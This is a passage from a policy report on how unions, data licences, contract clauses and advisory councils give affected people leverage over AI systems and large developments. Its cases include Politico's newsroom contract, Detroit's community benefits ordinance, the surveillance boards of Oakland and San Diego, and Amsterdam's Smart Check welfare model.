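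Enforcement was also slow. Twenty-one months passed between the first grievances and the agreement to close the tools. The contract gave the union no way to suspend a tool in the meantime, and the union had promised not to strike. Its right to take disputes to arbitration ends when the contract expires in January 2027, but the clause that reserves management's rights continues during any gap before the next contract.

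Workers have a bargaining status that most affected people lack. The law required Politico to negotiate with the union, and the company needed the members' work and got three years without strikes in return. A subscriber who read that *Roe v. Wade* was still the law had no rights under the contract. Readers benefited because the journalists also cared about accuracy, but the union could trade the oversight duty for higher pay in the next contract without asking readers. Most journalists lack this bargaining status too. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review, only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022.

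### AI terms in other union contracts

Journalists at the digital publisher Ziff Davis won stronger job protection in July 2024, a week after a practice picket and just before a walkout planned for Amazon's Prime Day sale. CWA (2026), a case study by the Communications Workers of America, NewsGuild's parent union, reports that the contract bars the company from using generative AI to lay people off or cut salaries. A joint subcommittee gets advance notice of planned AI uses and evaluates them. Human editors must review AI-generated content, and the company must disclose it conspicuously.

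The contract is less strict about what AI may do. A reporter for Nieman Lab who reviewed it found no specific limits on using AI to write headlines or draft whole articles, as long as human editors direct and review the work. The ban on layoffs may also be hard to enforce. If the company introduces a writing tool in March and cuts ten jobs in September, citing lower advertising revenue, the union has to prove that AI was the cause.

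Hollywood's writers and actors won their first major AI terms in 2023, after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Under the writers' contract, a studio could not require a writer to use AI and had to disclose when material it gave a writer came from AI. AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Under the actors' contract, a studio needed an actor's consent to create a digital replica and had to describe how it would use the replica. For a wholly synthetic performer that took a human's place, the studio only had to give the union notice and a chance to bargain. Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026.

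The actors' union's 2025 video game contract lets performers suspend their consent, during a strike, to the use of their replicas to generate new material. A company that has already recorded an actor's voice therefore can't keep generating new material from the replica during the strike if the actor suspends consent. Few other AI terms let the affected people stop a use themselves.

NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* reports that employers are reluctant to accept enforceable terms for a technology that keeps changing, and that some Guild members went on strike to get them. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* quotes a September 2026 report on McClatchy, a newspaper company that had introduced a tool to rewrite articles for different lengths and audiences. A reporter in Tacoma discovered the tool when she found a colleague's feature republished in choppy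 prose without his byline. Her union has made AI policy a centrepiece of its contract campaign.

### A licence for Māori speech data

People without a union may still have something a developer needs, such as data, but they usually sell it outright. *Who benefits from "inclusion" in Generative AI?* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024) illustrates this with an invented example. A technology company pays Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, a one-off fee to label photographs of Vietnamese artefacts. The company keeps the data and the image generator she helped to improve, and her neighbours must pay to use the generator.

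Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of its speech data instead. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It offers data and tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Users need permission, and their projects must benefit Māori.

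A licence can carry conditions, so Te Hiku can agree to a language-learning app and refuse a surveillance product. A court would find "benefit to Māori" a difficult standard to apply, but Te Hiku can withhold recordings it has never released without going to court. Once it has shared them, the main problem is detecting breaches, because it is hard to tell from a finished model which recordings its developer used.

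The licence binds only people who need data from the broadcaster Te Hiku. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper partly on Māori speech gathered from the internet, without using Te Hiku's collection. Benefit claimants are in an even weaker position, because the agency already has their records and claimants who withheld them would lose their benefits. Dalal and colleagues also point out that companies may find that usage licences conflict with their profit motives.

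### Why software is harder to contract over than a building

Lancaster's water cap is simple to write because the data centre won't move and the size of a gallon won't change. Terms for an AI system are harder to write because the system can change the day after the parties sign. The vendor may replace the model, or the deployer may adjust a setting. If fraud software flags every claim that scores above 80 out of 100, lowering the cut-off to 70 could double the number of people under suspicion without any change to the model. The error rate can also rise when the software is used on a different group of people, for example when an agency applies software developed for housing benefit to disability benefit.

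The harm also has to be measured across many cases. One reading from a sound meter can show that a data centre is too loud. But if a contract allows software to wrongly flag 5% of honest claimants, one wrongful flag doesn't show a breach. That takes data from hundreds of cases, and each claimant sees only their own.

Finally, the same model may serve hundreds of places. A city can't inspect or alter the model as freely as a building within its boundaries, and the vendor may have promised other customers that the model will stay the same.

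### The parts of a workable clause

Suppose a city's benefits office wants software to flag claims for possible fraud, and an association of claimants has enough leverage to negotiate. The table contrasts vague terms with enforceable ones.

| Term | Vague wording | Enforceable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The office will use the software to support fraud prevention | The office will use it only to select housing benefit claims for a caseworker to review, and will not share scores with anyone else |
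| Events that reopen talks | The office will consult on significant changes | The office will give 60 days' notice of any new model, cut-off score, purpose or group of claimants, and will keep the old version until both sides agree or an arbitrator decides |
| Measured limits | The office will monitor for bias | The software will flag no more than 5% of honest claimants, overall and in each listed group |
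| Human review | A human will remain in the loop | A caseworker will read the whole file and record a reason before stopping any payment |
| Suspension | The office will take appropriate action | If the software fails an audit, the office will stop using its flags within five working days, until it passes a new one |

The list of permitted uses works best if it is closed, so that any unlisted use needs a new agreement. Politico's contract instead allowed new AI in general, subject to notice and some conditions. The term on reopening talks also differs from Politico's. If talks failed, Politico could go ahead after 60 days, whereas the benefits office would have to wait for an arbitrator. That puts claimants closer to the position of a German works council. The clause would need an exception for urgent security fixes, perhaps with a duty to test the repaired software within two weeks.

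Human review can easily become a formality. A caseworker who must review 200 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, barely enough to read a file. A limit of 20 a day would allow 24 minutes. The caseworker also needs the authority to overrule the software without justifying every disagreement to a manager.

A clause that grants a right to suspend the software should specify what replaces it. Otherwise the office might respond to a failed audit by freezing every claim the software would have checked, which would harm the people the clause is meant to protect. The agreement could require the office to keep paying claims and to choose cases for review at random. The office also needs matching rights in its contract with the vendor, including the right to refuse an update and to obtain records of past flags. Without them, it may break its promise to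 claimants for reasons it can't control.

Public agencies have begun to put some duties towards residents into their contracts with vendors. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amsterdam procurement strategy that requires vendors to show how they will engage citizens throughout a project. The city was still testing how to evaluate this. A vendor could hold well-attended workshops and still deliver software that flags too many honest people, so the engagement requirement does not replace a measured limit on wrongful flags.

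### When 28 errors in 400 break a 5% cap

The contract has to define what the 5% is a percentage of. Suppose the city has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are dishonest, and the software flags 5% of the 9,800 honest ones, or 490 people. If it also flags 160 of the dishonest claimants, then 490 of its 650 flags, or about 75%, are wrong. The office and its critics could then truthfully cite error rates of 5% and 75% for the same software.

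To check the cap, an auditor draws a random sample of claimants, including people the software did not flag. Investigators who have not seen the flags review each case, and the auditor sets aside those they find dishonest. With 2% of claimants dishonest, a sample of 408 should leave about 400 honest people. The auditor finds that the software had flagged 28 of these 400, or 7%.

This looks like a breach, but it may be bad luck. If the true rate were exactly 5%, samples of 400 would contain 20 errors on average, and about one sample in twenty would contain 28 or more. The contract therefore needs to fix the size of the sample and the number of errors that counts as a breach. The choice determines which side bears the risk of a misleading sample:

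| Rule for a sample of 400 | Errors that count as a breach | Chance that software at exactly 5% fails | Chance that software at 7% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate in the sample must not exceed 5% | 21 or more | 44% | 7% |
| Claimants must show that the true rate is above 5% | 28 or more | 5% | 47% |
| The office must show that the true rate is below 5% | 13 or more | 96% | Almost none |

The last two rules allow a one-in-twenty risk of wrongly deciding that a side has proved its case. If the auditor finds between 13 and 27 errors, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. If a contract promises only "no more than 5%", a judge or arbitrator must choose among these rules after the dispute has begun, when each side knows which rule favours it.

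A larger sample makes the audit more reliable. With 1,600 honest claimants, 96 errors (6%) would be enough to show that the true error rate is above 5%, and software with a true rate of 7% would fail about 95% of the time. Because investigating so many people is expensive, the contract could start with a sample of 400 and require the larger one only if the first contains 21 or more errors. The office would suspend the software if the second sample contained at least 96 errors. Software with a true error rate of exactly 5% would then be suspended after about 2% of audits, and software with a rate of 7% after nearly 90%.

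An overall cap can also hide much worse treatment of a minority. If one honest claimant in ten speaks little English, the software could flag 23% of that group and 3% of everyone else, and still average 5%. A random sample of 400 would include only about 40 people from the group, too few for a reliable estimate, so the auditor would need to sample the group separately.

### What participatory AI projects hand over

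Researchers and companies increasingly invite affected people to help design AI systems, but seldom on terms as firm as these. Saxena and colleagues find limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI. Projects differ widely in how much influence participants have over the final decision, and some offer only what critics call "pseudo-participation". Birhane and colleagues note that participation has no agreed minimum standard. The more than 49,000 online workers who helped label ImageNet, a large collection of images for training AI, participated in it in a very loose sense, but had no say in what anyone built with it.

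*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) examined public documents from four participatory AI projects in urban planning, several of which Mushkani had worked on. Three projects partly explained how particular contributions had changed the system, and the fourth did not explain this at all. Only one stated what it paid participants. The projects may have done more than they wrote down, but outsiders could not check whether anyone's advice had made a difference.

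Mushkani proposes to fix this with a Participation Ledger, a record that links each contribution to the change it prompted and to a test that others can repeat. In an example from the proposal, residents at a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a waterfront promenade. The process would then run as follows:

1. A community representative, called a steward, records the problem, along with the residents' terms on consent, privacy and payment.
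2. The developers change the instructions given to the model and add a check for accessible paths.
3. They write a test from a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the residents helped to define.
4. The first version passes, but a later version fails the same test.
5. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation in that city's consultations until the developers fix the problem and the system passes again.

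The repeatable test is the most useful part of the design. It turns a complaint made at one workshop into a condition that every later version has to meet, which addresses the problem of models that change after the agreement is signed. The voucher resembles the right to suspend in the benefits example, except that a community representative can use it directly. The ledger would let people detect whether anyone had altered or deleted old entries, though it could not ensure that the developers recorded every complaint.

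No one has yet shown that the ledger works in practice. Mushkani checked that software could store and validate sample entries but did not deploy the ledger in a public agency. Mushkani also acknowledges that the ledger is "not a legal instrument" and that enforcement depends on contracts and institutions.

Its template for a procurement contract has a significant gap, because it does not make ignoring a voucher a breach. A supplier breaks the contract if it fails to deliver the ledger's records, which must list any active vouchers and whether they are being enforced. But a supplier could keep a paused feature running, record the voucher as "not enforced" and still comply. One more sentence would close the gap by requiring the supplier and the agency to disable the feature within a fixed time. Residents would also need a right to enforce that sentence, because the contract is between the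 agency and its supplier.

### Bargaining with the deployer

Most of the terms described here bind the organisation that puts the system to use, so they don't require the developer to train a different model for each community. Developers can reasonably refuse to do that, because they cannot negotiate the design of a general-purpose model with every town, school and workplace that might use it. If 300 cities each demanded different training, the developer would have to maintain 300 models.

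Politico's journalists only had to bargain with Politico, not Capitol AI, to close Report Builder. McClatchy's rewriting tool runs on Anthropic's Claude, but the union can negotiate over the tool without asking Anthropic to change the model. Mushkani limits vouchers to what the adopting organisation controls, so a city could pause a feature in its own consultations while other customers continued to use it. Two cities could buy the same fraud software and choose different cut-off scores. The city with the higher cut-off would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud. Local people can debate that trade-off without knowing how the model works.

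Local terms take staff time to audit. In the benefits example, a full two-stage audit requires about 2,000 investigations. At two hours each, that is 4,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for two caseworkers. A large city could spare the staff, but a small town probably could not. Towns that use the same version of the system could share some tests, although an error rate measured among one town's claimants may not hold in another.

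Some decisions, such as what data the developer trained the model on, are also beyond the reach of local terms, and cities would need to act together to influence them. Hollywood offers a partial precedent, since the studios negotiate through a single alliance and one contract covers hundreds of companies. Cities could similarly agree on a common set of terms and buy only from vendors that accept them. A vendor might change its model to avoid losing fifty cities as customers, even if losing one would hardly affect it.

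## Giving an advisory council real powers

Many people affected by an AI system have no union or association to bargain for them. A government can set up a council to speak for them and require officials to hear it before approving a project. Detroit has done this for large property developments since 2016. Oakland and San Diego do it for police cameras and other surveillance technology. Amsterdam consulted a council that included benefit recipients about software for screening welfare applications. None of these councils could refuse a project, so their influence depended on lesser powers, such as seeing documents early or making officials answer them in writing.

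### How Detroit's neighbourhood councils work

In November 2016, Detroit residents voted on two competing ordinances. A coalition of community groups proposed requiring developers to sign binding agreements with representative local groups for any project worth at least $15 million that received at least $300,000 in tax incentives. The City Council proposed a less demanding version, which the mayor and business leaders backed. The council's version won 53% support against 46% for the coalition's, according to *Detroit’s Community Benefits Ordinance*, a World Resources Institute study (Saha, Fraser and colleagues, 2024).

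The winning ordinance covers projects that cost at least $75 million and also need a sizeable subsidy. The developer must be seeking either more than $1 million in city tax relief, or city land worth at least $1 million at a below-market price and without open bidding. Whitaker (2023), in *Proposed amendment to Community Benefits Ordinance/ International Border Crossings*, sets out the city code as it stood that April. Under it, a project goes through these steps:

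1. The planning director draws an "impact area" around the project, and the city mails an invitation to the people who live there.
2. Residents nominate candidates for a nine-member neighbourhood advisory council. Residents elect two members, the planning director picks four and City Council members pick three.
3. Within 72 hours, the new council receives the development agreements, revenue forecasts, environmental studies and an analysis of whether the project needs its subsidy.
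4. The city holds at least five public meetings, at which the council raises concerns and asks for benefits.
5. Members get at least a week to review the proposed benefits before the city asks them to vote or to sign a letter of support.
6. The City Council votes on the subsidy, and the agreed benefits become part of the city's contract with the developer.

The developer must attend meetings but does not have to accept any request. The planning director must send the City Council a list of the neighbourhood council's concerns, with a plan for addressing each one or a reason for not addressing it. If most members vote against the offer, they get more time to negotiate, but they cannot stop the City Council from voting. The City Council can also waive the whole process. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, with the addition of a written answer to the neighbourhood council's concerns.

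### What residents obtained

The first year showed that a developer could follow these rules and concede very little. WDET's *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance Yields Hours of Dialogue* examined four projects, worth $2.2 billion together, by the billionaire Dan Gilbert's property company, Bedrock. After 12 weeks of talks, Bedrock's agreements with the city contained two community benefits: it would tell residents about construction work and support job training, as it had for years. Five of the nine members of one advisory council wrote to the City Council that Bedrock's plans for a historic theatre were unsatisfactory, but Bedrock kept only the façade. It did add some green space to its designs. Bedrock's representative was pleased with the process and said it "did not slow us down".

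Later councils secured more benefits. For *Early Lessons From Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance*, Berglund (2021) analysed policies and interviewed 45 residents, planners, developers and activists. By then, ten projects had produced more than 160 distinct benefits. The American Planning Association's summary, *Who Benefits From Detroit's Development Boom, and How?*, puts the number at 168, including 24 improvements to parks and public spaces and 19 commitments on jobs and training. Another 19 dealt with construction, such as fencing, pest control and working hours.

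At least a fifth of the 168 benefits, or about 34, duplicated existing policies, so residents would have had them without negotiating. Councils did better when their members already belonged to community groups or development non-profits, much as better-organised Aboriginal groups did in mining negotiations. Berglund also found that the timetable often favoured developers and that members had uneven knowledge of planning and policy.

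The City Council amended the ordinance in 2021. The amendments raised the minimum number of meetings from one to five, widened the area in which people are notified and gave each neighbourhood council a non-voting seat on the committee that enforces its agreement. City officials told Saha and colleagues that members now receive all the essential documents when negotiations begin. A proposal to lower the cost threshold to $50 million failed by five votes to three.

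Even with better access to documents, members lacked the time and training to use them. Halima Cassells, who negotiated over the Fisher Body factory in 2022, told Outlier Media that her council received about 1,000 pages and was expected to return the next week. The city also pressed it to finish within eight weeks. The final agreement reserved three of the 433 homes for renters on half the area's median income.

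Saha and colleagues interviewed seven people in 2024, five of whom had served on a neighbourhood council, and watched all nine meetings about a project called the Future of Health. The interviewees valued being included, but several felt rushed. One thought developers came to residents with "a done deal" after years of talks with the city. City officials generally considered the process fair, and pointed out that negotiations need a definite plan to start from. Seven interviews are too few to show how common either view is, and the researchers did not set out to collect developers' opinions.

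The value of the benefits is also disputed. The Future of Health developers promised more than $600 million. The Sugar Law Center, a non-profit that monitors the ordinance, thought the true value was closer to $9 million because the developers' total included existing programmes and non-binding promises.

### Who sat on the councils, and who changed the deals

The objection that unelected coalitions lack a mandate also applies to Detroit's councils, because officials who may want the project choose seven of the nine members. A small electorate chooses the other two. For a soccer stadium in 2025, only residents who attended one meeting in person could vote, according to the City of Detroit's *Detroit City Football Club Stadium* page.

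In 2023 a council negotiated over District Detroit, a $1.5 billion plan for ten downtown buildings. Its chair was a partner in one development firm, and another member was a vice president at another. The ordinance bars people with a financial interest in the project's developer from serving, but not people who work in the same industry. Linda Campbell, of the advocacy group Detroit People's Platform, told Outlier Media that the members were closer to business interests than to residents. Jonathan Kinloch, a member who was also a county commissioner, replied that the members were residents too and that the ideas in the agreement had come from public discussion.

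After the neighbourhood council had signed, City Council members spent hours changing the deal in public before approving about $748 million in tax breaks, as Bridge Michigan's *Detroit OKs $748M tax breaks, $1.5B downtown redevelopment* reported. The developers needed those members' votes. Only the council president, Mary Sheffield, voted no. Sheffield (2023), in *No Vote on District Detroit Proposed Development*, objected that the developers had only a "target" of buying $100 million in goods and services from local and disadvantaged businesses. As written, a single Detroit company could have received all of it.

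The soccer stadium agreement has some firmer terms. BridgeDetroit reported that the agreement guarantees arena workers a minimum wage of $17 an hour and requires the owners to stay neutral if workers want to unionise. As with Nashville's soccer stadium, the agreement set wage terms that state law stops the city from legislating. Residents also wanted a $1 fee on each ticket to pay for home repairs, but did not get it. The club is to give community organisations $1.2 million over 12 years and is seeking $88 million in tax incentives.

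On the same day, the City Council approved a tax break for a $50 million women's basketball centre that had no neighbourhood council. A youth academy planned for the same site might have pushed the cost over $75 million, but the owners treated it as a separate project and denied splitting the plan to avoid the ordinance. Council member Gabriela Santiago-Romero has concluded that the ordinance will never get residents enough in return for the tax breaks they fund, and she would rather tax arenas.

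The process still ends in approval for very large projects. In November 2026, eight of nine members signed a letter supporting the agreement for the Renaissance Center, a riverfront complex that Bedrock and General Motors want to redevelop (Cunningham, 2026, *RenCen project*). The City Council approved the $2.2 billion plan seven to two later that month (Ulcinaite, 2026, *Detroit City Council approves $2.2B Renaissance Center redevelopment plan to move forward*).

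### The city's record of kept promises

Detroit's civil rights department reports on the developers' commitments twice a year. Zander (2025), in *Community Benefits Ordinance Biannual Report*, lists 620 of them:

| Status in December 2025 | Commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 254 | 41% |
| On track | 236 | 38% |
| Not started | 126 | 20% |
| Off track | 4 | Under 1% |

All four commitments that were off track belonged to one project, the redevelopment of the Herman Kiefer hospital. The "not started" category is more worrying than it may appear, because a developer that never builds can leave its commitments there for years. The category includes half of the 100 District Detroit commitments and all 26 for a 2019 project called the Mid.

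These figures are better evidence than most cities have, but they count a promise of construction signs the same as a promise of affordable housing. They also depend heavily on forms that developers fill in. In August 2021, the city's report on Stellantis's expanded car factory listed nothing as off track, although neighbours were already complaining of fumes. The next month, state regulators cited the factory for the first of several air quality violations. The city later marked the company's promise to obey the law as off track, but Saha and colleagues found that it never penalised Stellantis. By December 2025, the city counted 60 of the company's 67 commitments as completed and the other seven as on track.

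### Oakland's commission and the licence plate cameras

A board that reviews surveillance technology is about as close as an American city comes to a neighbourhood council for AI. In Oakland, the mayor fills the Privacy Advisory Commission's nine seats with the City Council's approval (DeVries, 2015, *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission*). The commission spent 18 months developing the city's surveillance ordinance, which the City Council passed unanimously in 2018 (City of Oakland, *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance*).

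The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires city staff to notify the commission's chair before they seek money or invite proposals for new surveillance technology. Before asking the City Council for approval, staff must give the commission an impact report and a use policy. The report covers the technology's costs, possible algorithmic bias, alternatives and record in other places. The policy specifies who may use the technology and for what purposes, how long they may keep the data and who they may share it with.

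The commission can recommend that the City Council adopt, change or reject the policy, and staff must show the council any changes the commission proposes. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can take the policy to the council without one. The council makes the final decision by public vote. Unlike the data centre agreements, this process covers how a system behaves and how it is rolled out. An approved use policy is also legally enforceable.

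The commission has had the most influence by writing rules. It sponsored the 2021 amendments, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. These banned the city from using face recognition, some other biometric surveillance and predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. With a ban like this, the commission doesn't have to fight each new product separately, though the City Council still had to vote for the ban.

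The commission had less success with a single contract in 2025. Oakland's police wanted to keep using 292 Flock Safety licence-plate cameras and add 40 with live video. Critics feared that federal immigration officers would get the data. In October the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal, according to Piedmont Exedra. A City Council committee then heard from more than 100 people, most of them opposed, and split 2–2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie would keep the plan from reaching the full council.

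The contract reached the full council less than a month later and passed 7–1. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) lists Rowena Brown, one of the two committee members who had opposed it, among the votes in favour. The council did, however, require the police to seek other vendors through public bidding during the two-year contract, according to Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras*. That concession cannot be credited to the commission alone, because residents had also filled the council chamber, other cities were dropping Flock, and the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, had sued Oakland over how its police shared camera data.

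### San Diego's board lost powers as well as votes

San Diego adopted a similar ordinance in 2022 after a dispute over streetlights. The city had begun installing "smart" streetlights in 2016 to save energy and study traffic. The lights also had cameras, and police began requesting footage in 2018. Before the new law passed, the police chief threatened to withdraw officers from federal task forces unless the council exempted them, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council Passes First Reading of Amended Surveillance Ordinance* (2022).

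In 2023 the San Diego police proposed a new streetlight system with licence plate readers. The city's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously advised the City Council to reject the proposed policies. A draft of the board's advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, states that the police had not provided critical information the ordinance required. The council approved the streetlights that August anyway. In November the board unanimously recommended contract terms, partly because the proposed contract did not stop the vendor from sharing data. The board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) records these events.

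The ordinance had also set the volunteer board an almost impossible task, because city agencies had only one year to get all their existing surveillance technology reviewed and approved. StateScoop reported more than 300 technologies, so the board would have had to review over 25 a month. In August 2023 the City Council extended the deadline to September 2026. This cut the average to about six a month, but also let agencies keep using technology that no elected body had approved under the new law.

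In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the ordinance. The majority thought the law was inefficient and covered uncontroversial equipment such as employees' key cards, Axios (2024) reported. But the amendments also exempted security cameras at public facilities, staff on federal task forces and a police database to which US Customs and Border Protection has access, according to Courthouse News. More than a dozen residents and privacy advocates spoke against the changes, KPBS (2024) reported.

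The police later used an emergency exception to avoid advance review. In July 2024 they cited it to activate streetlight cameras at 14 locations before the Pride festival, although the city would have known the date well in advance. In December 2025, after nearly six hours of testimony and debate, the City Council voted 5–3 to keep all 54 technologies it was considering, according to Tamrat in the newspaper Voice & Viewpoint.

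In the main dispute in each city, the elected council approved a purchase that its advisers had opposed. The advisers' successes are harder to count, because when the police rewrite a policy to satisfy a commission before the vote, nobody records it as a defeat for the police. Some of these changes are small. In April 2026, for example, Oakland's police agreed to add a statement about policy violations to a report on one surveillance tool, according to the minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026). The commission then recommended the report to the City Council.

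### Amsterdam's benefit recipients and Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation for possible fraud or error, and gave welfare recipients a chance to comment on it. Dutch law requires local governments to involve benefit recipients in welfare policy, and Amsterdam had a Participation Council of 15 recipients, advocates and other outsiders.

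MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together in 2025. They found the city had taken unusual care. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. When an early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, the developers adjusted the training data to correct this.

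The Participation Council still opposed the model because its members worried about discrimination and did not want the city to treat people who needed help as suspects. Better training data could not resolve this objection, which was about whether the city should score applicants at all. The city went ahead and tested Smart Check on real applications for three months in 2023.

In the test, Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved it. Bias also returned in a different form, as the model was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the project in late 2023.

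The council's advice therefore matched the city's decision but probably did not cause it. The city had heard the objections before the test and ended the project only after seeing the results. If Smart Check had found more errors with less bias, the city would have had a reason to keep it, and the council would have had no way to stop it. The case is encouraging mainly because officials measured the harms and gave up a project they had spent years developing.

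### Councils that companies appoint

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company asked the board about a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it.

Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and the company paused the plan. Their formal vote had not prevented the announcement. The threat of public resignations, along with wider criticism, seems to have been more effective, but the members who resigned could not use that threat again.

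Axon's promise on face recognition did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. The board's advice had delayed the product for six years, but the people on the watch list had no agreement they could use to prevent the test.

Most company councils in 2026 still have only the powers the company chooses to give them. OpenAI, for example, created a council of eight experts on well-being in 2025 and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Such a council can warn a company early, and its members can resign publicly if the company ignores them. Members are usually experts in the harms rather than representatives of the people harmed.

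Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board. It has committed to carry out the board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law, and it funds the board through a separate trust. The board's wider policy recommendations are only advisory. A company that screens tenants or job applicants could similarly let an outside panel overturn individual rejections. That would help the people who appealed, though the company would still decide how the software treated everyone else.

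### How the councils compare

| | Detroit | Oakland and San Diego | Amsterdam | Axon's former board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Residents elect two of nine; officials pick seven | Officials appoint members | Seats for recipients, advocates and other outsiders | Company chose experts |
| Timing | After the developer has a plan, before the subsidy vote | Usually before the vote on a purchase | Before the live test | Before the police drone trial, but not before the school announcement |
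| Information | Set list of documents within 72 hours | Impact report and use policy | Explanations from the city | What the company shared |
| Budget | No fund for lawyers or experts | Volunteers who rely on city staff | City support | Company money |
| Duty to answer | Written response to each concern | Public vote by the elected council | City could proceed over objections | None that outsiders could enforce |
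| Delay or refusal | More time if most members object; no refusal | Up to 90 days in Oakland; no refusal | Neither | Neither |

Oakland and San Diego give their advisers the best combination of timing and information, at least on paper. Staff must explain what a system will do before the elected council votes, which gives journalists and residents something specific to challenge. Amsterdam did best at including the people its system would assess. Only Detroit's process regularly produces contractual promises, because developers want a subsidy and expect to give something in return.

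A right to delay helps residents only if the system is off in the meantime. San Diego's long review period suited the agencies because they could keep using most of the technology while they waited. Amsterdam's applicants would have benefited from a pause before the live test, but their council could not order one. Delay would matter more for a new data centre, where a 90-day hold would cost the developer about $6 million at the $2 million a month in the earlier invented example.

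### Powers that could change a decision

Councils could be improved without giving them a veto. Saha and colleagues recommend that Detroit's residents elect at least five of the nine members, and that members be paid. They also want each council to have legal help and a neutral mediator who answers to it rather than the city. John Goldstein, who advises community groups around the United States, told Outlier Media that residents should elect every member and that talks should start before a developer has a fixed plan. He pointed to Somerville, Massachusetts, where developers of large projects must negotiate with a neighbourhood council chosen by residents.

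Changing the deadline rules could matter just as much. Under Oakland's ordinance, a commission that does nothing for 90 days loses its chance to advise. The city could start the 90 days only when staff have supplied every required document. This would have helped San Diego's board, which could not delay the streetlights until the police answered its questions. An independent official could decide whether the file was complete, so that a board couldn't stall indefinitely by asking for more.

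An advisory council could also have the power to make approval harder without making it impossible. For example, an elected council might need a two-thirds majority to approve a technology its advisers had opposed. Under this rule, Oakland's 7–1 vote for the Flock contract would still have passed. San Diego's 5–3 vote in December 2025 would have fallen one vote short if the city's advisory board had opposed the technologies. Elected officials would still make the decision, which addresses the worry that a few unelected volunteers could block a police force from buying equipment most voters want. Advisers would have the most power when elected officials were already divided.

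The rule would also need protection from the officials it constrained. San Diego's City Council narrowed its surveillance ordinance by an ordinary vote less than two years after adopting it. A council could repeal a two-thirds rule the same way, unless the rule was in the city charter, which in California only voters can change.

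## Checking whether the promises are kept

A coalition or council that wins a promise has to check whether the company kept it and whether the same thing would have happened without the agreement. Suppose a developer keeps a promise to build 100 affordable homes. If a city rule already required 80 of them, the agreement added only 20. If the developer would have built all 100 anyway to get a tax credit, the agreement added none. Good records can show whether the company kept its promise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from the rules already in force or from a similar project that had no agreement.

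### What the L.A. Live coalition won and gave up

In *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?*, Marantz (2015) asked both questions about the L.A. Live agreement, using contracts, public records and interviews with 30 people. The agreement was a fair test of CBAs because it had a broad coalition, experienced lawyers, a public text and written reporting duties, all of which CBA advocates recommend.

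In May 2000 the developer Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG) announced that it would build hotels, shops, offices and homes around the Staples Center arena, close to some of the poorest neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. The coalition that formed in response grew to include 29 organisations, two of them unions, and about 300 residents. It wanted its own contract partly because the city was bad at enforcing city rules. An evaluation for the city council had described the city's approach to its 1997 living wage law as "remarkably passive".

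The unions brought political influence, but they also narrowed the coalition's demands. The coalition could threaten to sue under California's environmental review law, but the president of the hotel workers' union was wary of delaying a project that would probably create many permanent union jobs. Some members wanted to rethink the whole design, but that did not happen, and the project left out most of the environmental measures the coalition proposed.

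In return for AEG's promises, coalition members agreed to support the project, for example by testifying at public hearings, and waived legal claims, including some under the environmental law. The city council approved the project three months later, and the city went on to provide subsidies that officials valued at $82 million in 2005. Marantz then traced what happened to each main promise:

| Promise | Binding? | Result |
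|---|---|---|
| 70% of jobs pay a living wage | No | Reportedly met in 2013; earlier years unknown |
| Yearly wage report to the city | Yes | None until 2014 |
| 50% of jobs go to local or low-income applicants | No | Unknown |
| Yearly hiring report to the city | Unclear | Never found |
| Coalition can meet prospective tenants before they sign leases | Yes | Kept, but changed no choice of tenant, according to AEG |
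| Affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes built | Unclear wording | Met, mostly by part-funding homes elsewhere |
| $1 million for parks and recreation | Yes | Paid |
| Park projects finished within five years | Unclear | Park on time; recreation centre almost six years late |

### Thirteen years without a wage report

AEG filed its first wage report on the day Marantz emailed the company's lawyer to ask for one. The request may therefore have caused the compliance that the research was meant to measure. Until then, neither the city nor the coalition had obtained a report, though the contract plainly required one.

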